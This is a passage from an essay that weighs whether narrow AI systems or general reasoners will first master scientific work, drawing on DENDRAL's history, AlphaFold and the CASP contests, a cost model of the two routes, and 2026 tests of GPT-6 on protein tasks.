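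But Ngo doubted that people could divide every complex task into services. While writing his reply, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and general knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. The same difficulty arises in chemistry when a surprising result makes a researcher doubt the instrument, the sample and the theory at once. Separate services could examine each of these, but something would have to decide which doubt to pursue.

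Ngo accepted that a general system could have separate parts. He objected to divisions that people specify, or that they can at least understand. Developers were already getting better results by training a whole system at once and letting its internal divisions form during training. He pointed out that if "service" also covered those learned parts, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service, and the word would no longer exclude a general agent.

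Shared abilities are another reason to combine services. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, and if many services also need the same faculties, training each one separately would be wasteful. A combined system that picked up new tasks quickly would also save the work of retraining. Ngo took human generality as further support for combining services, which is a form of the argument from evolution.

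Even if every service were narrow, something would have to choose among them. Ngo expected that an overseer able to combine them for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. He guessed that Drexler would reply that the overseer could itself be made of services with limited jobs. The two then disagree about how well such an overseer would perform compared with a unified one, and neither could settle that by argument in 2019.

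The objection is weaker for a single science, because the overseer would only need to understand that science. Chemists sometimes use ideas from physics, statistics or even economics, but perhaps a narrow system could learn the few it needs. Much of the disagreement between Bensinger and the forecasters of narrow systems is therefore about how much outside knowledge the overseer needs.

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Ngo contrasts training a system on each task developers want it to perform with training it broadly and relying on it to generalise to new tasks with little or no further training. The task-by-task approach suits work that offers many examples and quick feedback. It is much less suited to work like running a research programme, because a single project may take ten years and no two projects are alike.

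### Broad training and its price

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, revisited Drexler's report and found much of it still sound. Developers were still using deep learning, and he expected millions of AI systems rather than one giant mind. But he thought the report had left out foundation models, such as large language models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He didn't blame Drexler for this, because the report came out just as fine-tuning was becoming popular for language models.

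Barnett had read the report as predicting that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, starting with the cheapest, and that automation would spread slowly through the economy. He admitted that Drexler may not have intended this. Training a separate model for each task made some sense when training was cheap, but it is extremely wasteful when each model needs a huge amount of computing. Developers pay most of the cost of a foundation model once and spread it across all the tasks.

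The saving can be worked out with assumed numbers. Let *G* be the cost of building a general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to one task, and *n* the cost of building a narrow system for one task from scratch. For *k* tasks, the general route costs *G* + *ak* and the narrow route costs *nk*. The general route is cheaper when

*k* > *G* / (*n* − *a*)

Suppose that *G* is 1,000 million dollars, *n* is 20 million and *a* is 1 million. The threshold is 1,000/19, or about 52.6, so the general route is cheaper from 53 tasks upwards. At 52 tasks it costs 1,052 million dollars and the narrow systems cost 1,040 million. At 53 tasks it costs 1,053 million and the narrow systems cost 1,060 million. At 500 tasks the general route costs 1,500 million and the narrow systems cost 10,000 million.

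With a fixed budget, these cost figures also imply which systems would arrive first. A developer with 100 million dollars a year can build five narrow systems every year. On the general route, the same developer would have nothing ready for ten years, but could then add 100 tasks a year. A science of 40 tasks would take 8 years by the narrow route and 10.4 by the general one, while a science of 60 tasks would take 12 years and 10.6. Under these assumptions, narrow systems will be first to do many single tasks, and may even be first to do a whole science if it has few enough tasks.

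The general model is useful outside chemistry, though, so chemists don't have to pay for it alone. If ten fields share its cost equally, each pays 100 million dollars and the threshold falls from 53 tasks to 6. If AI companies have already built the model to sell to programmers and office workers, a chemist need only compare the cost of adapting it, plus the company's fee, with the cost of building a system from scratch. This is the best economic argument for Bensinger's forecast, since it applies even to someone who doesn't care whether the system is general.

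In his own, more extreme illustration, Barnett supposed that automating each task separately would cost 1 trillion dollars, while a general model would cost 999 billion and adapting it to each task would cost 1 billion. Both routes would cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks the narrow route would cost 10 trillion dollars and the general route just over 1 trillion. On these assumptions, society would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. Barnett called this the opposite of Hanson's prediction, but added that generality improves by degrees, so the change might be less sudden.

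The formula leaves out several things that could reverse the result:

- It assumes that both routes perform equally well. An adapted general model may be worse than a system designed around the structure of one problem, or it may do tasks that no narrow system can do at any price.
- It treats every task as equally expensive. The last few tasks in a science could each cost more than all the others combined, and a task without usable data may defeat both routes.
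- It ignores what narrow systems can borrow from each other. If developers share data and designs, as Hanson expected, each new system costs less than the one before. With *n* at 5 million dollars, the general route is cheaper only above 250 tasks.
- It counts the cost of building systems but not of running them. If a general model costs one cent more per use than a narrow system, the extra running cost cancels the saving of 19 million dollars on one task after 1.9 billion uses.

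Barnett expected running costs to bring specialisation back. After adapting a general model to a task, a developer would compress it as far as possible while keeping its performance acceptable. A translation model could lose much of its breadth this way, but a model that runs a company probably couldn't. Many of the systems in use might then be narrow, as Drexler predicted, but they would be poor evidence against Bensinger's forecast because they would be derived from a few general models.

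### Choosing the narrow route

Some people want developers to build narrow systems even if general ones would be cheaper, because they think the danger comes from generality. A May 2023 post expresses their hope in its title, *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*. If narrow systems can cure diseases and design better batteries, there is less reason to accept the risks of AGI.

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, makes a more detailed proposal. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to stop developers from building them, partly by limiting how much computing power developers may use. Developers could still build tools without that combination, including highly intelligent narrow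 systems and broad systems with little autonomy, so his proposal only partly favours narrowness.

European law already distinguishes between the two kinds of system. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather is exempt from those duties however good it is, though other parts of the Act may apply to it. The duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. They raise the cost of a general model, but probably by far too little to change which approach is cheaper.

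People sometimes group Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" with these, although it concerns a system's goals rather than its breadth. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the non-profit LawZero, explained the idea in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026. He would train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, rather than to imitate what people write or give answers they like. He hopes such a model would have no goals of its own, just as a weather model has no goal of making it rain.

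Scientist AI would still be broad. Bengio wants to build it with nearly all the data and methods behind today's leading models, and first intends it as a safeguard that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. Those actions could involve software, medicine or finance, so a predictor that understood only chemistry would be of little use. He also proposes turning the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. If Scientist AI were the first system to do all of a chemist's work, that would support Bensinger's expectation that general reasoners come first, even if Bengio were right that it was safe.

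Timing partly determines whether any of these choices could change which kind of system is built first. Before anyone has built a capable general model, a limit on computing power can stop developers from building one. Once such models exist, developers have already paid the main cost, and a government that wanted chemists to use narrow systems would have to restrict access to the general ones or pay for narrow ones. It would also have to test how broad each system's abilities are.

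Competition makes restraint difficult. Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies focus entirely on small improvements to their current methods because they fear falling behind. He also said that companies and countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one's rational choices are bad for everyone. Ngo had earlier argued against Drexler that we shouldn't rely on worldwide coordination to keep people from building dangerous general agents. Bengio nevertheless wants an international agreement, perhaps beginning with a group of democracies.

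Even a successful ban on general models would only delay them. Narrow systems would still have to learn to do the whole of a science, and if they cannot do so without general reasoning, the ban would leave the work to humans. If they can, a ban could lead to narrow systems being built first, and Bensinger's forecast would be wrong. That would not refute his argument about which kind of system is easier to find, because the order would reflect what people had allowed.

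## Identifying molecules: DENDRAL, 1965 to the 1980s

Attempts to build a general reasoner are almost as old as AI research. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in *Report on a general problem-solving program*. It was meant to be a single program that could solve any suitably described problem, according to *GPS*, a textbook chapter from O'Reilly.

GPS kept its method separate from its knowledge of any particular problem. The method, means-ends analysis, finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The bottom disc is on the wrong peg, so moving it becomes a goal, but the discs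 above it are in the way, so clearing them becomes the next goal.

GPS was an unsuccessful attempt at a general reasoner. It could solve puzzles and prove theorems, but it never solved real-world problems. Somebody had to supply the possible states, the permitted actions, and the differences that each action reduces. That takes a few lines for a puzzle with three pegs, but for chemistry it would be most of the work. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), who built a later program for chemists, wrote in their retrospective *DENDRAL* that the designers of general systems had not ignored specialised knowledge but had not appreciated how much of it intelligent behaviour needs. When the designers moved from toy problems to useful ones, the knowledge overwhelmed their search methods, and programmers could not encode it all.

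### Working backwards from fragments

The DENDRAL project began at Stanford in 1965 with a much smaller aim. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, wanted a real scientific problem in which to study how people form hypotheses from data. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested one from his work for NASA, which planned to use a mass spectrometer to look for signs of life on Mars. Lederberg wanted a way to identify compounds that no library listed.

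A mass spectrometer fires electrons at the molecules in a sample and breaks them into fragments. Electric and magnetic fields sort the charged fragments by mass, and the instrument records how common each mass is, producing a mass spectrum. A chemist then has to work out which molecule would break into those pieces. The formula alone doesn't identify the molecule, because the same atoms can usually join in many ways, each with its own chemical properties.

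In principle, a chemist can use physics to calculate how a given molecule will break, though this takes a great deal of computation. The chemist cannot run the calculation in reverse to find the molecule from its fragments. DENDRAL's builders therefore used a method they called plan-generate-test. The program used the data to narrow down the possible structures, listed those that remained, predicted a spectrum for each, and compared the predictions with the real spectrum.

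### Glycine in four steps

Glycine, the simplest amino acid, has two carbon atoms, five hydrogens, one nitrogen and two oxygens. In 1971 Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, reported how the program identified it:

1. The usual rules about how many bonds each atom forms allow 38 arrangements. An algorithm that Lederberg had devised could list every arrangement exactly once. Rules about unstable groups of atoms removed 26, leaving 12.
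2. While building each structure, the program checked its pieces against the spectrum. A piece with two carbons, three hydrogens and two oxygens has a mass of 2 × 12 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 59. If the spectrum had no line at 59, the program abandoned every structure that contained this piece. Checks of this kind left 8 candidates.
3. For each candidate, the program predicted a spectrum from rules about which bonds break.
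4. It compared the predictions with the real spectrum, excluded seven candidates and ranked the correct one first.

The predictions differ because the molecules have different bonds to break. Glycine and methyl carbamate have the same formula, but only glycine's two carbons are joined to each other. Cutting that bond gives fragments with masses of 30 and 45. In methyl carbamate, cutting any one of the single bonds between non-hydrogen atoms gives masses of 15 and 60, 16 and 59, or 31 and 44. A strong line at 30 is therefore evidence for glycine.

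Larger amino acids were harder:

| Amino acid | Possible structures | Chemically plausible | Left after using the spectrum | Rank of the correct structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycine | 38 | 12 | 8 | 1st |
| Alanine | 216 | 50 | 3 | 1st |
| Serine | 324 | 40 | 10 | 1st |
| Threonine | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | 1st |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | tied for 2nd |

Leucine has only four more carbon atoms than glycine but hundreds of times as many possible structures. Testing excluded all but 11 of its 288 candidates.

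Amino acids were a convenient family because the program could assume that every bond breaks, one at a time, and be nearly right. That assumption failed for other families, so the builders added a planning step that used rules from an expert. Each rule linked a pattern of lines in the spectrum to a group of atoms. When the program found the pattern, it required every candidate to contain that group. It could then treat the group as a single large atom, which greatly reduced the number of combinations. For amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, Feigenbaum and his co-authors estimated that the specialised methods were up to 30,000 times faster than the most general methods in the same program.

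The builders also tried a method close to GPS's means-ends analysis. They would propose a structure, predict its spectrum, and adjust the structure to reduce the difference from the real spectrum. This failed because a very small change in a molecule can change its spectrum completely, so the difference between the spectra was not a usable measure of progress. Lindsay and colleagues could find no adjustments that reliably brought the two closer.

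### Meta-DENDRAL

Taking rules from experts was slow, so the team wrote a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, to derive them from data. It took as input the known structures of a set of molecules and their spectra. For each line in a spectrum, the program looked for breaks in the molecule that could have produced it. It then searched for features that the broken bonds shared across many molecules, proposed rules, and refined them against the data. Each finished rule, like an expert's, specified where a molecule containing a certain arrangement of atoms would break.

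In 1976 the team published the method in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*, with rules for several classes of ketoandrostanes, a family of steroids. Two years later, members of the project published a similar program for nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that uses magnetic fields to study molecules.

Gray (1987), in *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, denied that the program had ever derived new knowledge, although he had co-written several of the project's papers. He pointed out that the rules applied only within well-defined classes of compound, and so did not help with unknown substances in general. They were also poor at separating candidates within a class, because the program favoured breaks shared by many of its example molecules. A break that occurs in the same place in every candidate does not help a chemist choose between them. The steroid rules may well have been both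 new in print, as the team believed, and of little use in a laboratory.

Meta-DENDRAL also depended on a great deal of human preparation. People had chosen how to represent molecules and which kinds of break the program should consider. It automated the writing of rules within a framework that chemists and programmers had built for one technique.

### How it compared with chemists

In 1971 DENDRAL's builders claimed that it was an expert on some families of molecules, even compared with the best human performance. They wrote that it performed as a novice or worse on the other families, which made up "most of chemistry". The team had worked on amino acids and several families of fairly simple compounds, including ketones, ethers, alcohols and amines. It later added steroids, including estrogens and sterols from marine organisms.

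By 1993 they were more modest, saying that the full program had rivalled non-expert chemists on the classes of compounds for which it had the necessary knowledge. It did better on one unusual task, analyzing unseparated mixtures of estrogens. It correctly identified the number of compounds in a mixture and their structures, which required more cross-checking than a person could do thoroughly by hand.

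The comparisons with people were less impressive than they sounded. In one, graduate students had to identify a molecule from only its composition and mass spectrum. In another, postdoctoral researchers had to list all the structures that a given set of atoms could form. Gray objected that neither task was realistic, because a chemist normally also knows where a sample came from and how it was isolated. Specialists understood this, but other readers took the results out of context, and some accounts claimed that DENDRAL surpassed all humans at its task.

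The builders also ran an informal check on more realistic problems. They gave the program the constraints that chemists had reported in about a dozen published papers, and looked for structures that the chemists had missed. The program often found alternatives that fitted the constraints, but further experiments showed that the chemist's structure was right in all cases except one. In that case, the chemist agreed that he had overlooked a few structures that might be correct. The program was more thorough than the chemists, who may have chosen correctly because they used knowledge that they had not written down.

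### Fifty rules and thousands of hours

To recruit an expert, Lederberg showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry. Djerassi saw that the program was stupid but that it ran. He assigned people from his laboratory to help, especially Alan Duffield, who worked almost daily with Bruce Buchanan of the DENDRAL team. Buchanan was not a specialist in mass spectrometry, and the retrospective describes their conversations as time-consuming and error-prone. Chemists had never fully written down how they read a spectrum, so Duffield and Buchanan had to work out the rules as they went.

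The result was roughly 50 rules for interpreting spectra, covering ten families of compounds. Encoding the knowledge for the whole system took thousands of hours of work, and very little of it would have helped with another branch of chemistry. Rules about how estrogens break apart can't be used to predict how fast a reaction goes or to choose a catalyst, so a team working on those problems would have had to find other experts and start again, probably with a different way of representing the problem.

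The team tried to avoid writing rules for each family. A later version of its testing program used a general theory that allowed any bond to break, subject to a few restrictions such as leaving double bonds intact. This theory applied to unfamiliar compounds but often could not distinguish similar structures. To distinguish those, the program still needed detailed rules for their family.

The effort of writing rules by hand explains why DENDRAL's knowledge did not spread across chemistry, but not why chemists made so little use of the parts that already worked. None of the ten guesses Lindsay and colleagues offered about that involved hand-coding. They suggested, for instance, that chemists had not heard of the program, that it was too expensive, that it took too long to learn, and that some people thought machines should not do their thinking for them.

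A more convincing explanation is that DENDRAL solved a problem chemists rarely had. Its most useful part was CONGEN, which listed every structure that met constraints supplied by the chemist. In a demonstration, it returned 47 structures for a formula with 12 carbons, 14 hydrogens and one oxygen, plus nine further constraints. The builders thought the program made an important contribution only when it returned between about a dozen and a hundred structures. With only a few candidates, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and with a thousand the problem was still unsolved.

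Gray could trace only about eight published uses of CONGEN. He estimated that a graduate student studying natural products found three or four new compounds a year, and he thought working out their structures was the only intellectually stimulating part of the job. Few students would want to give that part to a computer. Even if they did, a ranked list of candidates would not prove a structure. Proof required X-ray crystallography or newer forms of magnetic resonance. Buchanan and Lederberg (1988) answered him in *On Gray's Interpretation of the Dendral Project and Programs: Myth or Mythunderstanding?* Five years later, though, they and their co-authors agreed that the effect on organic chemistry had been "quite limited". By then the complete program no longer ran, because it had too few users to justify maintaining it.

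### An early arrival on a small part of chemistry

DENDRAL became useful at a scientific task decades before any general reasoner did. Its builders saw this as support for what Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, later called the knowledge principle, the idea that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge and that a simple method of inference is enough to use it. This is close to Hanson's view that content matters more than architecture. The retrospective sensibly adds that DENDRAL's success while general systems were failing does not settle which approach is better.

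The order of arrival in the 1960s is a poor guide to what to expect once machines can acquire their own knowledge. This is mainly because people then had to enter nearly all the knowledge by hand, whether they were building a narrow system or a general one. Under that condition the narrow system will almost always come first, since each new field means starting again. Lindsay and his colleagues even thought this kind of knowledge engineering was a prerequisite for general intelligence. Language models have since learned chemistry without it, and many present-day chemistry systems build on them.

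DENDRAL also fell far short of the whole-field performance in Bensinger's forecast. It contained no information on polymers, quantum chemistry, melting points or crystal forms, and only about a dozen chemical reactions. It could not choose a compound worth studying, extract it from a sponge, or run the spectrometer. According to Gray, isolating compounds and re-identifying familiar ones took up most of a natural-products student's time. If working out new structures took a twentieth of the year, a program that did it instantly and perfectly would speed up the student's work by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 5%.

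## Protein structure: AlphaFold

AlphaFold is a series of neural networks that DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. It learned from structures that biologists had already measured, whereas DENDRAL's builders drew its rules from a series of conversations with a chemist. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 beat every other method by a wide margin, and two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is probably the best example for people who expect narrow systems to come first.

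A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape helps determine what the protein can do, such as which other molecules it can attach to. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from an organism's genes, but measuring the shape can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 different proteins had a measured structure, compared with billions of known sequences.

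Researchers had tried for more than 50 years to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Some simulated the physical forces within the chain, but this takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins, and the physical models were not accurate enough. Others compared a protein with its evolutionary relatives for clues to its shape. Neither approach came close to experimental accuracy in most cases where nobody had measured the structure of a close relative.

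### The CASP contest

Since 1994, researchers have compared their methods for predicting protein structure every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures other scientists are about to publish, so nobody can train a system on the answers. Teams had three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and independent assessors then compared these with the measured structures. Most CASP targets are harder to predict than a recently measured structure chosen at random.

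CASP's main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and count how many residues are close to where they should be. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

GDT = (*P*1 + *P*2 + *P*4 + *P*8) / 4

*P*1, *P*2, *P*4 and *P*8 are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their measured positions. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 angstroms wide. If a prediction places 60% of residues within 1 angstrom, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 95% within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 95)/4 = 81.25. A residue half an angstrom from its measured position counts towards all four percentages, while one 5 angstroms away counts only towards the last.

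A few large errors affect the GDT score less than they affect an ordinary average error. Suppose a prediction for a 100-residue protein places 95 residues 1 angstrom from their true positions and a loose tail of five residues 30 angstroms away. The GDT score is 95, but the root-mean-square error, which squares each distance before averaging, is about 6.8 angstroms, which would suggest that the whole prediction was poor.

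DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the hardest category of the 2018 structure-prediction contest. For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced it with a completely different network, AlphaFold 2, whose median score was 92.4, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, with most details right, while the second-best predictions scored below 60 and had only the overall shape right. After excluding the 5% of residues that fitted worst, Jumper and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 angstroms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

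A group from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that, averaged over all targets, the Baker group's predictions were 1.00 standard deviations better than the typical entry and DeepMind's were 2.65 better. During the contest the assessors knew DeepMind only as group 427. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group either was close to solving the folding problem or had cheated. John Moult, who founded CASP, concluded that the problem was solved for single protein chains.

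### From a sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences, mostly from other species. One of these databases covers 2.2 billion sequences. The program lines up the sequences it finds so that matching positions share a column. The relatives are useful because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. If a mutation makes one larger, the two may no longer fit, and a second mutation that makes the other smaller can repair the damage. Two positions that vary together across thousands of relatives are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. The program can also use the structures of a few relatives if biologists have measured them.

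The main part of the network, called the Evoformer, works on two tables. One contains the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues, which comes to represent their relative positions. The network updates both tables 48 times, each time using patterns in the sequences to revise the pair entries, which in turn affect how it processes the sequences.

Distances in space have to be consistent with each other. If residue A is 5 angstroms from B, and B is 6 angstroms from C, then A can't be more than 11 angstroms from C. DeepMind therefore designed the network to update its information about each pair of residues using the other two sides of every triangle that contains the pair. The network had to infer the distances, but its designers built in the fact that proteins exist in three-dimensional space.

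A second part, the structure module, converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly shifts and rotates them. It is allowed to break the chain, so it can correct one region without moving the rest. The whole network then runs three more times, each time using its previous output as input. For some proteins the network finds the final shape within the first few layers, but for a small and very difficult coronavirus protein it kept rearranging the structure almost to the end. The network also estimates how accurate its prediction is for each residue, so a biologist can see which parts to trust.

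DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, using entries released up to April 2018. Training adjusted the network's connections to bring predicted positions closer to measured ones. DeepMind also hid some residues in the lined-up sequences and trained the network to fill them in, which taught it how residues at different places in the sequence vary together.

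The developers then used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences from a general sequence database, and kept the predictions it was highly confident in. They trained a new network from scratch, taking three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from the archive. They gave the new network fewer related sequences and only part of each chain, so it had to learn to reach the same answer from less evidence, rather than only learning the old network's mistakes. Its accuracy improved considerably.

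### AlphaFold 3 and the contests since

Baker's laboratory and its collaborators published RoseTTAFold, a network built on related ideas, in 2021. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports accuracy approaching that of AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate when it could find fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it did badly on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different chains.

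AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It replaced the Evoformer with a network called the Pairformer. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* explains that the Pairformer does not itself rely on residues changing together during evolution. This matters for antibodies because an antibody and the molecule it attacks have no long shared history in which their residues could adapt to each other. Unlike its predecessor, AlphaFold 3 produces coordinates by starting with atoms in random positions and removing the randomness step by step.

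CASP (2026) describes a large improvement in predicting groups of proteins in 2022, followed by signs of a plateau in 2024. Predictions for single proteins had little room left to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that at least one entrant in 2024 predicted the correct overall fold for every target. For the 2026 contest, the organisers looked for targets that current systems fail to predict well. Their rule of thumb is that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can model it well.

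The results of an international competition in protein structure prediction were announced at the end of November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for China's Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The information came from the Tianjin centre, so this is the winners' own account. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of the resulting structures.

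EnsembleFold is a small example of what Drexler described, a collection of narrow services that does better than any one of them. The part that chooses among the services can be narrow too, because it only has to judge which structure is most accurate. Ngo's doubts about an overseer concerned work in which someone has to decide what to do next, which choosing a structure doesn't require.

Narrow systems have been particularly weak at predicting the structure of antibodies attached to their targets, but they seem to be improving quickly. Geodesic Intelligence, a company of about 15 people, claims that its NovaAtom-Lite correctly predicts 79.1% of the contact surfaces between antibodies and their targets on FoldBench, a public set of test problems. Portfolio's *Küszöbön az újabb tudományos áttörés* (2026) reports the company's figures for its rivals, which are 75.6% for IsoDDE, from DeepMind's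 sister company Isomorphic Labs, and 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. These figures deserve less trust than the results of a blind contest because the company is comparing its own product with competitors.

### Why a narrow system could win

Protein structure prediction suits a narrow system unusually well. The task is always to turn an amino acid sequence into a set of atomic coordinates. A program can score those coordinates against a measured structure, both during training and in a contest. Before AlphaFold, thousands of laboratories had spent decades measuring structures it could learn from.

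Nate Soares, the president of Bensinger's institute, accepts this explanation. In Rutt's podcast interview *EP 327*, he called protein folding "a very crisp problem" because scientists can check an answer, even if the check is expensive. He compared the task to training on a million proteins with known shapes and then predicting the shape of another, similar protein. He contrasted this with problems that nobody has ever solved, where a system would have to apply deep skills learned on easier problems.

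Soares also recalled that in the 2000s, sceptics suggested that even a superintelligence might not be able to solve protein folding. Some pointed to proofs that finding the best possible fold is NP-hard, which means roughly that with every known method, computing time grows unmanageably as proteins get longer. The objection failed because real proteins do not always reach the best possible fold either. Soares uses the story to argue against underestimating AI, but it also raises a problem for his own side. A problem that people thought might defeat a superintelligence turned out not to need general reasoning, so how hard a scientific problem looks is a poor guide to which kind of system will solve it.

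Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science works, sees AlphaFold as mainly a story about data collection. A simple calculation supports this view. If each of 100,000 protein structures took one person only six months to determine, collecting the data took 50,000 person-years, while training the network took about eleven days.

But every team in the 2020 contest could use the same archive, and the runner-up's typical error was almost three times as large as DeepMind's, so the design of the network clearly mattered. Other researchers came close to matching that design within about a year, but nobody could have replaced the archive in that time. Nielsen therefore seems right that the archive was harder to obtain, though he underrates the design, which decided who won. If he is right, we should expect more successes like AlphaFold only in fields that have, or can afford to build,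 a comparable archive.

Like DENDRAL, AlphaFold had no serious general competitor when it arrived in 2020. The most capable general system of that year, GPT-3, could not do arithmetic reliably. The fact that the narrow system came first is therefore also weaker evidence about the two routes than it appears. A comparison with the general reasoners of 2026 is more informative.

### GPT-6 on the same task

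In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 models could work on proteins using reasoning and ordinary programming tools but no specialised biology models. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the latest models matched or beat specialised ones on most of its tasks, including designing small proteins to attach to a given target and ranking sequence changes by their effect on stability. The models were still clearly weak at predicting complete structures.

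HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* reports average TM-scores that show the size of that weakness. TM-scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 indicates that the prediction has the right overall fold.

| System | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.26 |
| Unreleased OpenAI research model | 0.38 |
| ESMFold2, a specialised predictor | 0.93 |

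On average, therefore, even OpenAI's best model does not get the overall fold right, six years after AlphaFold 2 got most of the details right. Critics have pointed out that OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it trained on, so the models may have memorised some answers. Memorised structures would have raised the scores, so this possibility only strengthens the conclusion.

The design results are more favourable to general reasoners. GPT-6.2 designed the backbones of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and 35 of the 322 proteins that a laboratory made attached to their targets (about 11%). Specialised models chose the sequences for those backbones and selected which candidates to make. In another experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for parts of antibodies, and 128 of 182 attached to their targets. Attachment is only the first requirement for a drug. OpenAI acknowledges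 that it hasn't shown the models designing a new protein from start to finish on their own.

Specialised models were first at both prediction and design. In design, a general reasoner seems to have caught up on many tasks within a few years, if OpenAI's own tests are a fair guide. It can also take instructions about where a protein should attach and how many coils it should have, which a specialised model would need new software or more training to accept. General models are improving at prediction but remain far behind.

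### What AlphaFold leaves to biologists

AlphaFold can't decide which protein is worth studying, detect that a predicted structure contradicts an accepted theory, or plan or run an experiment to resolve the contradiction. Some research agents built on language models call AlphaFold when they need a structure, but the language model makes those decisions.

AlphaFold also does not explain how a protein folds. The network's intermediate structures are successive predictions of the final shape, and they need not resemble the path that a real protein follows. Researchers do not fully understand how the network arrives at its predictions. *Starting at Go* compares studying the network to neuroscience, where researchers damage or disconnect one part of a brain to learn what it does. DeepMind did something similar by removing parts of the network, and found that many mechanisms each contributed to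 its accuracy.

Some proteins have no single shape to predict. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold 2 as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which works well for a rigid protein but is incomplete for one that switches between several shapes as it works. CASP now tests predictions of such sets of shapes separately. Other proteins stay partly disordered, and their form depends on conditions in the cell such as acidity. In October 2026 UA.News' *美国联盟获最高5170万美元研究蛋白质错误折叠* reported that a US government health agency would give a group of laboratories up to $51.7 million to study these disordered proteins. The group plans to make new measurements and train AI models on them, so scientists are still collecting the kind of data for these proteins that AlphaFold's developers could download.

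Unfamiliar molecules are also hard to predict. In CASP's 2024 assessment, predictions of how small molecules attach to proteins were often less accurate than experiments, especially when few similar examples existed. For RNA and DNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly when there was no related structure to copy from.

### Testing the reply that this is only one task

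AlphaFold performs one task, predicting protein structures, whereas Bensinger's forecast was about all the work in a field. Those who expect general reasoners first can fairly point this out, but they could say the same after every narrow success. If narrow systems mastered drug molecules next year and moving proteins the year after, each would again be only one task, and no such success would ever count against the forecast.

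To test the reply, both sides would have to agree in advance on a list of tasks in one field. For structural biology, the list might include choosing a protein, producing it, measuring or predicting its shape, explaining how it works and deciding what to study next. Each year, an independent group could then record which tasks narrow systems and general reasoners can each do as well as an expert. If Bensinger is right, narrow systems should stay ahead on tasks with a large data archive and an agreed score but stall on the rest, which general reasoners should master first. If narrow systems also began to choose questions and explain results as well as biologists do, while staying incompetent outside biology, that would be evidence against his view.

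CASP can't serve as this test because every target in it has a measured answer, and both forecasts are compatible with narrow systems doing well on such targets. The tasks that would distinguish the forecasts take much longer to judge. Experts could compare proposals from biologists and machines without knowing which were which, but it may take years of work on a question to find out whether it was worth asking.

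## Weather forecasting: learned models and professional forecasters

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, and professional forecasters publish predictions for the same places and times as the models do. Models can therefore be compared with working experts more directly than in structural biology. Meteorologists have made this comparison most carefully for tropical cyclones, called hurricanes or typhoons depending on the ocean.

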